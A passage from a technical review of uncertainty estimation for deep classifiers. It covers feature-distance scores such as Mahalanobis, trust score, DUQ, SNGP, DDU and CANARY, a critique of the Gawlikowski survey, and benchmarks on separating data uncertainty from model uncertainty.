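The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. The rest is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which is how an ordinary last layer computes a logit. But the cancelled term carries information about how far the input lies from all the classes, and the Mahalanobis score keeps the term.

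The argument shows that Gaussian features lead to a softmax classifier, but using a softmax classifier does not guarantee that the features are Gaussian. As evidence that real features are close enough to Gaussian, Lee and colleagues classified images by the nearest class mean and got about the same accuracy as with the softmax.

### An ambiguous point and an unfamiliar one

Suppose a network has two features and two equally common classes, A centred at (0, 0) and B centred at (4, 0). Both have unit covariance, so the Mahalanobis distance equals the Euclidean distance. The softmax confidence in A is 1 / (1 + exp(−½(d_B² − d_A²))), where d_A and d_B are the distances to the two centres.

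| Features | Squared distance to A | Squared distance to B | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 17 | 0.9997 |
| (2, 0) | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| (0, 5) | 25 | 41 | 0.9997 |

Softmax flags the ambiguous point (2, 0), and distance flags the unfamiliar point (0, 5). About 14 per cent of class A's own members have a squared distance above 4, the value for (2, 0), but only about four in a million have one above 25, the value for (0, 5). Softmax cannot distinguish (0, 5) from the ordinary point (0, 1), because the squared distances to the two classes differ by 16 at both points.

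If every input came from A or B, this wouldn't matter. A prediction of A at (0, 5) would then be correct with probability 0.9997, and no other score could rank errors better than the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Distance helps in this example only if some inputs belong to neither class. Real networks don't match the example exactly, so distance might still help find their errors on known classes, but the example gives no reason to expect much improvement.

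### Results on unknown images

Lee and colleagues refined the method by changing each pixel of the input slightly in the direction that raises the score, which separated known from unknown images better in their tests. They also computed the score at several layers and added the results, weighted by logistic regression. The table shows how well a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 separated CIFAR-10 test images from images of house numbers. ODIN, an earlier method, also alters the input slightly but uses a softmax score.

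| Score | AUROC | House numbers rejected when 95% of CIFAR-10 images pass |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.899 | 32% |
| ODIN | 0.967 | 87% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.939 | 55% |
| Mahalanobis, altered input | 0.983 | 92% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 0.984 | 91% |
| Mahalanobis, both refinements | 0.991 | 96% |

The refinements account for more than half of the gain over the MSP, and Lee and colleagues tuned them on 1,000 images from the unknown collection they tested on. When they instead tuned on adversarial images, which a user can produce without knowing what unknown inputs will turn up, the AUROC against house numbers fell from 0.991 to 0.955. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested against scene photographs, it fell from 0.982 to 0.823, still above the MSP's 0.758.

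The score also detected adversarial images. For one strong attack on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, its AUROC was 0.958, compared with 0.822 for the best earlier detector. These experiments did not test whether the score detects ordinary errors on known classes.

### The trust score and nearest neighbours

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, did test for ordinary errors. Their trust score is

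distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one / distance to the predicted class.

The distance to a class is the distance to its closest training example. An optional first step discards the examples of each class in sparse regions, since these may be outliers. A ratio below 1 means some other class is closer than the predicted one.

Jiang and colleagues also allow the trust score to be computed from distances to the class centres. The score is then 4.1 for the ordinary point (0, 1), 1 for the ambiguous point and 1.28 for the unfamiliar one. Far from all the data, the two distances become nearly equal, so their ratio approaches 1. The trust score is therefore low for both ambiguous and unfamiliar points and doesn't distinguish between them.

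Jiang and colleagues prove that, with enough data and well-separated classes, a high trust score means that the classifier agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low score means that it disagrees. This result does not guarantee that the score will find errors, because even the best possible classifier is often wrong where classes overlap.

On five small tabular data sets, the trust score detected errors better than the classifier's own confidence for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. On digit images, its advantage over confidence shrank as the classifier became more accurate. On house numbers and CIFAR-10 it gave little or no improvement, and Jiang and colleagues call the CIFAR-100 result essentially negative. They suggest that the high dimension of the features is the cause. The type of network and its accuracy also differed between the small and large tasks,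 so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dimension.

A simpler score is the distance to the k-th nearest training example in feature space, whatever its class. It doesn't require each class to form a single cloud around its mean. Suppose the dogs in a training set form two clusters, at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), because half the photographs show whole animals and half show only heads. The class mean is (0, 0), where there are no dogs. A score based on the mean gives an input at (0, 0) the best possible score for a dog, although its nearest-neighbour distance is about 3. However, the system has to store the training features and search through them for every prediction.

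### When unfamiliar inputs get familiar features

All these scores fail if the network maps an unfamiliar input to the same features as a familiar one. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) calls this feature collapse. In the two-class example, the second coordinate does not help distinguish A from B. A network trained only to classify could drop it, and (0, 5) would then be at distance zero from the centre of class A.

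They illustrate the cause with a task in which the label depends only on the sign of x₁, although x₂ also varies between examples. The best classifier ignores x₂, so it treats (1, 1000) like any other input with x₁ = 1, even if x₂ never exceeded 3 in training. Whether that is a mistake depends on what x₂ measures. A doctor would want to know about such an extreme value if x₂ were a medical reading, but the network is right to ignore it if x₂ is the temperature on a distant planet. The training labels contain no information about which case applies.

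Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, point out that each layer can only keep or lose information about the input. Scores from early layers are therefore more likely to flag an input as unusual, even when the network classifies it correctly. In their experiments, feature density in late layers behaved more like an ensemble's uncertainty.

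### DUQ and its gradient penalty

Van Amersfoort and colleagues replaced the softmax layer with distances to class centroids. Their method, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), computes for each class

K_c = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²)),

where e_c is the centroid, W_c a trained matrix, n the length of the centroid and σ a length scale chosen by the user. The network predicts the class with the largest K_c and uses that value as the confidence score. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty methods, sets σ to 0.1. An average squared deviation of 0.01 per coordinate then gives a K_c of 0.61, and one of 0.09 gives 0.01. The values need not sum to one, so all of them can be close to zero for an input that fits no class. The radial basis function networks that Hein and colleagues recommended for inputs far from the data work on the same principle.

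Training pulls the features of each image towards the right centroid and pushes them away from the others. Each centroid is a moving average of the features of its class, which keeps training stable. To prevent collapse, the loss includes the penalty

λ (‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1)².

The gradient ∇ₓ describes how the sum of the K_c values changes with a small change in the input. The penalty discourages both steep and flat responses. On a toy data set of two interlocking crescents, a version that penalized only steep responses gave high confidence in regions without data, while the two-sided version did not.

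Van Amersfoort and colleagues describe their explanation for this as speculative. The gradient of a single number has only one direction in input space, so the penalty does not prevent the network from being insensitive to changes in other directions. Sensitivity can also reduce accuracy, because it may require the network to respond to irrelevant changes.

### SNGP and DDU

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced SNGP, which makes two changes to an ordinary network. The first, spectral normalization, caps the largest singular value of each hidden layer's weight matrix, which limits how much the layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. The second replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process layer, which passes the features through fixed random weights and a cosine, then through trained output weights.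 This layer also keeps a matrix that records how precisely the training data determine the output weights, and uses it to compute a variance that grows as the features move away from the training features, much as in the last-layer Laplace approximation. A prediction still takes one pass, with a small overhead.

An upper limit on stretching also limits shrinking, and so helps prevent collapse, when the network has residual connections, which add a block's input h to its output g(h). If g multiplies the distance between any two inputs by at most c, with c below 1, then the inputs remain at least 1 − c times as far apart after the addition. This guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With c = 0.5, ten blocks could still shrink a distance to about a thousandth of its original size, so the theory alone does not rule out near-collapse.

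*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (DDU, 2021) keeps the softmax and adds a feature density. DDU trains an ordinary classifier with residual connections and spectral normalization, then fits one Gaussian per class to the training features. The total density of these Gaussians at a new input measures model uncertainty, and the entropy of the softmax measures data uncertainty. Posterior networks also estimate a feature density, but during training. DDU gives the ambiguous point (2, 0) a density of 0.02 and an entropy of 1 bit, and the unfamiliar point (0, 5) a density of 0.0000003 and an entropy of about 0.004 bits. It therefore identifies the first point by its entropy and the second by its density. A system that uses both measures needs two thresholds, much as Li and colleagues propose scoring unknown inputs and errors separately.

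### Tests against ensembles and under shift

Van Amersfoort and colleagues report that DUQ matched or outperformed deep ensembles at separating clothing from digits and CIFAR-10 from house numbers. On the crescents, the ensemble was uncertain only along the boundary between the classes, because its members agreed almost everywhere else. DDU's developers report that it matched ensembles in various settings and outperformed other single-pass methods at OOD detection.

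*Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) compared several of these methods with its own, NUQ, which also works on the features from a single pass. DUQ at first failed to train a usable ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. It worked only after a switch from the gradient penalty to spectral normalization and a careful choice of settings. These are the OOD detection scores for CIFAR-100, in per cent:

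| Method | Against house numbers | Against scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 82.9 ± 0.9 | 86.5 ± 0.8 |
| Test-time augmentation | 81.6 ± 1.2 | 85.0 ± 2.7 |
| DUQ, modified | 88.7 ± 6.3 | 90.8 ± 6.7 |
| DDU | 89.6 ± 1.6 | 92.1 ± 0.6 |
| NUQ | 89.7 ± 1.6 | 92.3 ± 0.6 |

DDU and NUQ clearly beat the ensemble, and DUQ's results varied too much to rank it.

Nearly all this evidence concerns unknown inputs. Postels and colleagues (2020) object that OOD detection has nothing to do with any particular classifier, whereas model uncertainty should be high only where that classifier does badly. They warn that remedies for feature collapse may overfit to the OOD test. When they forced the features to retain enough information to reconstruct the input, OOD detection improved, but the score tracked accuracy less clearly on inputs close to the training data.

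In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021, published at a conference in 2022), Postels, Segu and colleagues tested single-pass methods under gradually increasing distribution shift and on semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. The methods scaled to these realistic tasks and detected OOD inputs well, but they were poorly calibrated under shift, which the researchers consider a serious obstacle to practical use. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) cite this work to caution that the reliability of such estimates depends on the network's architecture and training.

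### Why distance adds little to softmax confidence

In 2026, *A Canary in the Neural Mine* tested how well feature scores detect the errors of ImageNet classifiers. The test images belonged to known classes but looked different from the training images. The 77 test sets were 75 artificially corrupted versions of the ImageNet validation set, one set of photographs that classifiers find unusually hard (ImageNet-A), and one of drawings, sculptures and other renditions (ImageNet-R). The table gives the mean AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions.

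| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| Trust score | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |

The MSP detected errors better than every distance score on all three networks. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the Mahalanobis score was worse than chance, so misclassified inputs tended to lie closer to a class mean than correctly classified ones. The trust score came closest to the MSP, presumably because it compares the predicted class with other classes, as the softmax does.

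A score weaker than the MSP could still improve it in combination if it contained different information. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* argues that most feature distances do not. Training concentrates the differences between classes in the directions of feature space that the last layer uses. Those directions dominate an ordinary distance, so the distance mostly repeats the information in the MSP. In one test, measuring distance to the predicted class instead of to all training images raised AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when the score was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with the MSP.

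Adding a distance can even make error detection worse. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and combined scores by logistic regression. On ordinary test images, the results were:

| Score | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|
| MSP | 0.9230 |
| Entropy | 0.9233 |
| MSP and entropy | 0.9235 |
| Distance to the predicted class's centroid | 0.8224 |
| MSP, entropy and distance | 0.8814 |

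With the threshold set on 1,000 labelled images to limit the error rate to 5 per cent, the system accepted 84.8 per cent of test images using entropy and 80.6 per cent using the three-part score. With 250 labelled images, no threshold on the three-part score could guarantee that limit.

The regression could have given the distance a weight of zero, so the way of combining the scores must be partly responsible. The regression was fitted to data with only 76 errors, and it maximized likelihood instead of ranking quality. MSP and entropy also hardly vary among confident predictions, while distance does, so distance may have largely determined how those predictions were ranked. The study covers one network, one training run and a simple distance that ignores correlations between features, so it does not rule out better results with other distances.

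### What remains in the features

CANARY, the detector proposed in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, removes the directions that the MSP already covers before it measures a distance. It needs no further training of the network:

1. Take the features of correctly classified training images and find the 512 directions in which they vary most, by principal component analysis.
2. Remove these directions from every feature vector. For ViT-B/16, this leaves a residual with 256 of the original 768 dimensions.
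3. For a new input, measure the distance from its residual to the 100th nearest residual in the predicted class.
4. Convert the distance into s_r, the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance. Convert the MSP into a similar share, s_m, of images with a lower MSP.
5. Combine them as w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r, with the weight w tuned on ordinary validation images.

Suppose w is 0.8. An image with s_m = 0.30 and s_r = 0.01 scores −1.88, and one with s_m = 0.20 and s_r = 0.50 scores −1.43. The first image has the higher MSP, but CANARY ranks it as less trustworthy because its residual is so unusual for the predicted class.

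Nearest-neighbour distance does not require choosing a distribution for the residuals, and a suitable choice depends on the network. The residuals of ViT-B/16 are close to Gaussian, and fitting a separate Gaussian to each class did as well as nearest neighbours, with an AUROC of 0.748 against 0.747. Extreme residuals are much more common in Swin-B, another transformer, and the Gaussians did worse than nearest neighbours, at 0.740 against 0.760. Measuring distance to the predicted class also matters, because a distance to all training images loses information about how widely each class's residuals are spread. Classes with more widely spread residuals had higher error rates on all six networks examined (rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.64).

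The gains over the MSP are small and depend on the network. ObjectNet, in the table, is another set of photographs, taken with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints.

| Network | AUROC of MSP, ordinary images | Gain, mean of 77 sets | Gain, ImageNet-A | Gain, ImageNet-R | Gain, ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.878 | 0.0008 | 0.0023 | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.876 | 0.0012 | 0.0025 | 0.0062 | 0.0018 |
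| ConvNeXt-B | 0.871 | 0.0045 | 0.0135 | 0.0146 | 0.0077 |
| Swin-B | 0.861 | 0.0079 | 0.0113 | 0.0191 | 0.0146 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.848 | 0.0088 | 0.0156 | 0.0280 | 0.0174 |

The mean gain rises as the MSP gets worse on ordinary images, so a user can estimate the gain in advance from labelled validation data. Two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in fine-tuning fit this pattern. The one with the better MSP gained 0.0008, and the other gained 0.0042.

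CANARY's main advantage is that it rarely does worse than the MSP. Across five networks with 77 test sets each, its AUROC was at least as high as the MSP's in 379 of 385 cases, and its largest loss was 0.0002, compared with 0.133 for the trust score. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, CANARY raised the AUROC from 0.792 to 0.796 for a ResNet-18 and from 0.787 to 0.788 for a wide ResNet. A score based on distance to the decision boundary did better on both networks, with 0.801 and 0.800, but it fell up to 0.066 below the MSP on the ImageNet networks.

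The method cannot detect an error when the image's features are typical of the wrong class, because the residual then looks normal. Some of the errors it misses on ImageNet-A may be of this kind. CANARY raised ResNet-50's AUROC there only from 0.554 to 0.556, still close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

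## The survey by Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2021 to 2023

By 2021, people could get a confidence score for a classifier from dropout, ensembles, gradient scores, Dirichlet outputs or feature distances. Gawlikowski and 13 co-authors organized the field in a survey written mainly for people who know deep learning and plan to add uncertainty estimates to their own predictions. They posted it as a preprint in July 2021 and revised it in January 2022. *Artificial Intelligence Review* published the final version online on 29 July 2023. The German research ministry partly funded the work through a laboratory for AI in earth observation, which probably explains why many of the examples involve satellite images.

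### Five causes of uncertainty

The survey identifies five factors that make a prediction uncertain, tracing the data from a real-world scene through measurement and training to the prediction on a new input. The table illustrates the factors with a network that labels satellite images as settlement or forest.

| Factor | Example | Type of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Variability of the real world | Clouds cover the trees, or the trees have another colour | Model |
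| Error and noise in measurement | The image shows too little to tell settlement from forest, or has a wrong label | Data |
| Errors in the model structure | The network has too few or too many parameters | Model |
| Errors in the training procedure | Another random start leads to different weights | Model |
| Unknown data | The network receives pictures of cows and pigs | Model |

Only the second factor counts as data uncertainty. The other four depend on the training set, the network or the way people use it.

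The factors overlap more than the table suggests. Labeling a forest image "settlement" is a measurement error, but training on that image also changes the network's weights, and adding correctly labeled images would partly reduce the effect. Gawlikowski and colleagues acknowledge that label noise can cause errors in training, and they mention poor coverage of the data under both the first and the fourth factor. The list is therefore more useful for finding a remedy than for measuring how much each cause contributes. For example, winter images can be added to the training data if a network fails on snow-covered houses, but pixels that are too coarse require a better sensor.

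### Four families and their costs

The survey divides the methods into four families by how many networks they use and whether a network's output is fixed:

- **Single deterministic methods** use one pass through one network with fixed weights.
- **Bayesian methods** use a network whose output generally changes when the same input passes through it twice, as with dropout left on.
- **Ensemble methods** combine several networks with fixed weights.
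- **Test-time augmentation** runs altered copies of the input through one fixed network.

Single deterministic methods are either internal or external. An internal method builds the uncertainty estimate into the network and its training, as prior and evidential networks do. An external method adds an uncertainty estimate to a trained network without changing its predictions. Gawlikowski and colleagues cite a 2019 argument for external methods by Raghu and colleagues, who held that the prediction task biases the uncertainty estimate when one method does both. Raghu and colleagues therefore trained a second network to estimate the uncertainty of the first.

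The survey lists Oberdiek and colleagues' gradient scores among the external methods and describes them in one sentence, as using the model's slope. It then describes Lee and AlRegib's method as a similar idea that uses backpropagated gradients. This wording is misleading because both methods use backpropagation. The survey also describes Lee and AlRegib's results as state of the art but omits that they trained their detector on part of the collections they tested it on.

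Gawlikowski and colleagues compare the costs of the families as follows:

| | Single deterministic | Bayesian | Ensemble | Test-time augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks trained | 1 | 1 | Several | 1 |
| Forward passes per prediction | 1 | Several | Several | Several |
| Computation in training | Low | High | High | Low |
| Computation per prediction | Low | High | High | High |
| Memory, in training and in use | Low | Low | High | Low |
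| Solutions of the training problem covered | One | One | Several | One |
| Sensitivity to starting weights and training settings | High | Low | Low | Low |

"High" and "low" are relative labels based on the general idea of each family, not on measurements, and methods within a family can differ greatly. In a separate table, Gawlikowski and colleagues rate the computation needed to train three Bayesian methods as low for the Laplace approximation, medium for variational inference and high for sampling. Memory use also varies: a last-layer Laplace approximation may add little to one network, but Izmailov and colleagues' near-exact posterior consisted of 720 sampled networks. The survey also notes that sampling can in theory cover several solutions, although the table lists "one" for the whole Bayesian family.

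Some methods fit their assigned family badly:

| Method | Place in the survey | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Linearized Laplace approximation | Bayesian | Can estimate uncertainty in one pass, without sampling |
| Distilled ensemble | Ensemble | Makes predictions with one network and one pass |
| BatchEnsemble | Ensemble | Shares one set of weights, so it needs little extra memory |
| ODIN | Single deterministic, internal | Works on a finished network, like an external method |
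| Gradient scores | Single deterministic, external | Need a backward pass, which the count of forward passes leaves out |

Methods that combine families are also hard to classify. SNGP, for example, predicts in one pass but uses a Gaussian process in the last layer, so it has features of both the first and second families. Someone with a fixed computing budget should therefore check how much computation the particular method needs rather than rely on its family label.

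### Why uncertainty estimates are hard to judge

Gawlikowski and colleagues point out that the quality of an uncertainty estimate depends on the approximation used to compute it, so a bad result does not necessarily mean the underlying idea is flawed. They cite a 2019 study by Yao and colleagues in which different approximations of Bayesian inference gave estimates of different quality.

There is also no true value to compare an estimate with. Researchers could define the true uncertainty of an image as the disagreement among people who label it, but would then have to decide how many people to ask and how to choose them. Finally, researchers have not agreed on a metric, partly because the tasks differ. Regression, which predicts a number, uses intervals or standard deviations, while classification uses entropy and related scores.

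The lack of a true uncertainty value to compare against is less of a problem for error detection, since a labelled test set shows which predictions were wrong, but it still prevents anyone from checking a single score. If a classifier is 80 per cent confident about one scan and is wrong, the error neither confirms nor refutes the 80 per cent. The survey lists this inability to check individual scores among the obstacles to practical use, because measures such as expected calibration error (ECE) describe a whole test set and may reveal little about a small group of cases within it.

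The third problem also exists within classification. Gawlikowski and colleagues describe a version of ECE whose bins contain equal numbers of predictions rather than having equal widths. For the ten predictions in the earlier risk-coverage table, two bins of equal width gave an ECE of 0.033. With five predictions in each bin, the upper bin has a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 1, and the lower bin has a mean confidence of 0.716 and an accuracy of 0.6. The ECE is then 0.083, more than twice as high. The survey cites experiments in which the version with equal numbers depended less on the number of bins.

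Another example in the survey shows that a calibrated score does not always reveal the cause of the uncertainty. An overfitted two-class classifier assigns every test image to class A with probability 1, although half of the images belong to class B. Recalibration may change every output to 0.5, which matches the accuracy, but the uncertainty comes from a bad model rather than ambiguous images.

A footnote in the 2022 version of the survey defines both precision and recall by dividing by the number of positive samples. This is correct only for recall, so the survey's definitions are worth checking before use.

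### The tests that researchers chose

For the 2022 version, Gawlikowski and colleagues collected the tasks, data sets and baseline methods that papers on each family of methods used most often. The usual image sets were handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR, and ImageNet was also fairly common. Papers testing out-of-distribution (OOD) detection reused a few pairs of data sets, such as CIFAR and house numbers.

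The main tasks listed for Bayesian, ensemble and single deterministic methods are regression, calibration, OOD detection and resistance to adversarial attacks. Misclassification detection is not listed for any of them. The table lists the 2018 gradient paper by Oberdiek and colleagues only under OOD detection, although they also tested their scores on misclassified digits. Elsewhere, the survey explains how AUROC and AUPR measure the separation of right from wrong predictions. But it is much less useful for finding a classifier's errors than for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

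Most papers compared their method with dropout, deep ensembles and the plain softmax output. The other baselines depended on the family of methods. Papers on Bayesian networks most often added variational methods, while papers on single deterministic networks tended to add distance-based scores for OOD detection. Bayesian methods were also tested less often on large data sets such as ImageNet. These differences make it hard to rank the families from published results.

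### Which methods it favoured, and on whose experiments

The survey did not run its own comparison of the methods, so its judgements rest on other people's experiments. The journal version states that it used no data, and its one small demonstration shows a digit classifier making confident mistakes on rotated digits.

Ensembles perform best in the comparisons that Gawlikowski and colleagues cite. Gustafsson and colleagues (2020) compared ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout on computer vision tasks meant to resemble real use and found ensembles more reliable. Beluch and colleagues had found ensembles more accurate and better calibrated than dropout in active learning, where a network's uncertainty determines which examples people label next. The survey also relies on Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' original tests and on Ovadia and colleagues' comparison under distribution shift.

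Much of this evidence compares ensembles with dropout, which is only one Bayesian method. The survey summarizes Ovadia and colleagues as finding that ensembles seemed to perform best and to be more robust to shift, but it leaves out exceptions such as the advertising data, where an ensemble was no better calibrated than an ordinary network. Gawlikowski and colleagues infer from Gustafsson and colleagues' result that covering several solutions is "a powerful property" for real applications. Fort and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this, but better results than dropout do not prove it, and Abe and colleagues later questioned whether ensembles are necessary.

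The survey qualifies its recommendation of ensembles. It cites Rahaman and Thiery, who found that ensembles could increase calibration error when the networks were trained with mixup, and that temperature scaling of the averaged prediction could correct this. The survey suggests single deterministic methods, distilled ensembles and efficient Bayesian methods when memory or time is limited, and the Laplace approximation or an external method when the network is already trained. It considers prior networks to give comparable results with much less computation, but notes that such methods often need unknown examples in training.

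Its sections on applications show why these recommendations remain tentative:

- In **medical imaging**, uncertainty estimates can direct an expert to parts of a scan that the network may have outlined wrongly. Most of the cited studies used some form of dropout.
- In **robotics**, a drone may have too little computing power for many passes. It also sees a sequence of related images, which methods designed for separate photographs do not exploit.
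- In **earth observation**, the world has millions of types of houses, and no training set can contain them all. Gawlikowski and colleagues ask where an OOD detector should draw the line.

The survey calls out-of-distribution (OOD) detection perhaps the most important challenge for real applications. But a classifier may correctly label an image of an unfamiliar house or a blurred dog, and flagging that image would then only send a correct prediction to a reviewer.

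Gawlikowski and colleagues conclude that practical use in safety-critical work is still limited. They could not say which method is best for a given application, or whether newer methods beat older ones on real data, because nobody had published a broad comparison. They ask for a standard set of tests. They also want specialists in each field, who usually present one success, to compare several methods and report their weaknesses. Finally, they want methods to explain what caused a low confidence score. Without this, a doctor cannot tell whether the network was unsure because of a blurred lesion or an irrelevant mark on the image.

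### Other surveys and other orders

According to Gawlikowski and colleagues, the 2021 survey by Abdar and colleagues provides an extensive list of references for different fields of application and discusses open challenges. It is therefore a better starting point for finding earlier work in a particular field. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's survey, also from 2021, concentrates on the concepts of data and model uncertainty and ways to represent them, so it is more useful for understanding what the two terms mean. Gawlikowski and colleagues' four families are most useful for estimating the computing resources a method needs.

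In *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Deep Learning*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2023) group methods by whether they address data uncertainty or model uncertainty, and object that earlier surveys often overlook this distinction. The objection is only partly fair to Gawlikowski and colleagues, who explain which measures capture which type. However, they list only Bayesian methods as describing model uncertainty in their comparison table, while writing in the text that disagreement within an ensemble represents it too. The table may refer only to uncertainty about the weights, but a reader who used it alone could wrongly rule out ensembles.

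Gawlikowski and colleagues sort the five factors into data and model uncertainty, and He and colleagues base their order on the same division. Gillis and Trappenberg regard this division as a modelling convention, an objection that applies to both.

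## Separating data uncertainty from model uncertainty, 2017 to 2026

Kendall and Gal's *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) helped popularize the division between data and model uncertainty in deep learning. They wrote that data uncertainty "does not increase for out-of-data examples", whereas model uncertainty does.

Many researchers assumed that data uncertainty would flag ambiguous inputs and likely errors, and that model uncertainty would flag unfamiliar inputs. They expected to get both from the same set of sampled predictions, because predictive entropy is the sum of expected entropy, used to estimate data uncertainty, and mutual information, used to estimate model uncertainty. If the assumption held, a clinic could use the two estimates to identify blurred scans to repeat and scans of unknown diseases to send to a specialist.

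### Why error detection needs the total

A detector that used only mutual information or only expected entropy would miss errors. Mutual information is low when the dropout passes agree, even if every pass is unsure, as the earlier table of two passes showed. Expected entropy does not measure disagreement between passes. In that table it is 0.469 both when the passes contradict each other and when they agree on a probability of 0.9, although an error is far more likely in the first case.

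*JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating ensembles, compares an ensemble whose members are all uncertain to several doctors who each feel too unsure to make a diagnosis. This should worry a patient as much as doctors who confidently disagree would. Similarly, Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) that the source of the uncertainty may not matter if someone has to make a prediction anyway.

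### Ignorance and conflicting predictions

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) lists properties that uncertainty measures should have, including two that mutual information lacks. The first is that model uncertainty should be highest when every possible class probability is equally plausible, and the second is that it should not change when the range of plausible probabilities shifts without widening.

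Let θ be the true probability that a certain kind of picture shows a cat rather than a dog, and compare two beliefs about it:

| Belief about θ | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| θ is either 0 or 1, with equal probability | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both beliefs give an average cat probability of 0.5, so the predictive entropy is 1 bit. The expected entropy in the first row is the average of H(θ) over all values from 0 to 1, which is 1/(2 ln 2), or 0.72 bits. In the second row it is zero, since H(0) and H(1) are zero. Mutual information, the measure of model uncertainty, is the predictive entropy minus the expected entropy. It is therefore only 0.28 bits for a learner with no information about θ, but 1 bit, the maximum, for one that has ruled out every value except 0 and 1. Wimmer and colleagues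 conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

The second property fails by a smaller margin. The mutual information is 0.039 if θ lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.043 if θ lies between 0.45 and 0.85, a range of the same width. The paper gives 0.04 and 0.08, but the second figure appears to be a mistake.

Not everyone accepts the first property. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, note that it is controversial in statistics and decision theory. The experiments by Wimmer and colleagues are harder to dismiss. They trained ensembles of ten networks on growing shares of the CIFAR-10 training images and averaged the two estimates over the test images, on a scale from 0 to 1:

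| Share of training data | Data uncertainty | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| 2% | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The estimated data uncertainty of the test images fell to about a fifteenth of its initial value, although the images were as ambiguous as before. Most of the early estimate must therefore have reflected what the networks had not yet learned.

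The split also depends on the method. When trained on 1 per cent of the handwritten digits, a Laplace approximation gave a total uncertainty of 0.775, of which 0.766 counted as model uncertainty. An ensemble gave a total of 0.052, two thirds of which counted as data uncertainty. In another test, classifiers trained to tell tall rectangles from wide ones were given random polygons. With the Laplace approximation, the increase was almost entirely in model uncertainty, but with the ensemble both parts rose, contrary to the 2017 assumption.

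### Nineteen methods and several labels per image

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested the separation of data and model uncertainty on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The 19 methods they tested included dropout, ensembles, the Laplace approximation, evidential and posterior networks, SNGP and the Mahalanobis score. On ImageNet, they left out DUQ because of memory and stability problems. They added each of the other methods to a pretrained ResNet-50 and trained for 50 epochs. For methods that produce several predictions or a distribution over them, they tried up to 14 ways of computing a single score.

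ImageNet-ReaL and CIFAR-10H, in which several people labelled each image, have been used as a reference for data uncertainty. The entropy of an image's labels is zero if ten people all choose "cat" and 0.72 bits if eight choose "cat" and two choose "dog". A good data-uncertainty score should rank the images in the same order as this entropy.

Human disagreement is an imperfect reference for data uncertainty. Two people may label a sharp photograph of a rare dog breed differently because one of them doesn't know the breed, not because the image is ambiguous. Researchers also collect such labels in different ways. Many images have the same label entropy, so even an ideal score could not reach a rank correlation of 1, and nobody knows how high it could get.

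The two estimates from the entropy formulas were nearly interchangeable. Their rank correlation on ImageNet was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all 12 methods that allow the split, and on CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022), a smaller test, had found that ensembles were best at separating data uncertainty from model uncertainty, but on ImageNet the ensembles' two estimates were also strongly correlated.

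Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are rare in the ImageNet training set, so the network has less experience with them. Using a related decomposition, Mucsányi and colleagues estimate this unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45.

No method was best at everything on ImageNet:

| Task | Reference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | Clean or corrupted image | Mahalanobis best, DDU worst (AUROC 0.675) |
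| Ranking images by ambiguity | Entropy of human labels | Almost all methods between 0.37 and 0.46 in rank correlation, Mahalanobis uncorrelated |
| Detecting errors | Right or wrong prediction | Most methods within 0.014 AUROC of an ordinary network |
| Calibration | Accuracy at each confidence level | Large gains from the Laplace approximation and temperature scaling |

The Mahalanobis score ranked first because it was tuned on the same level of corruption used in the test, and it lost its advantage at the next level. Like other tests on shifted images, this one did not measure error detection.

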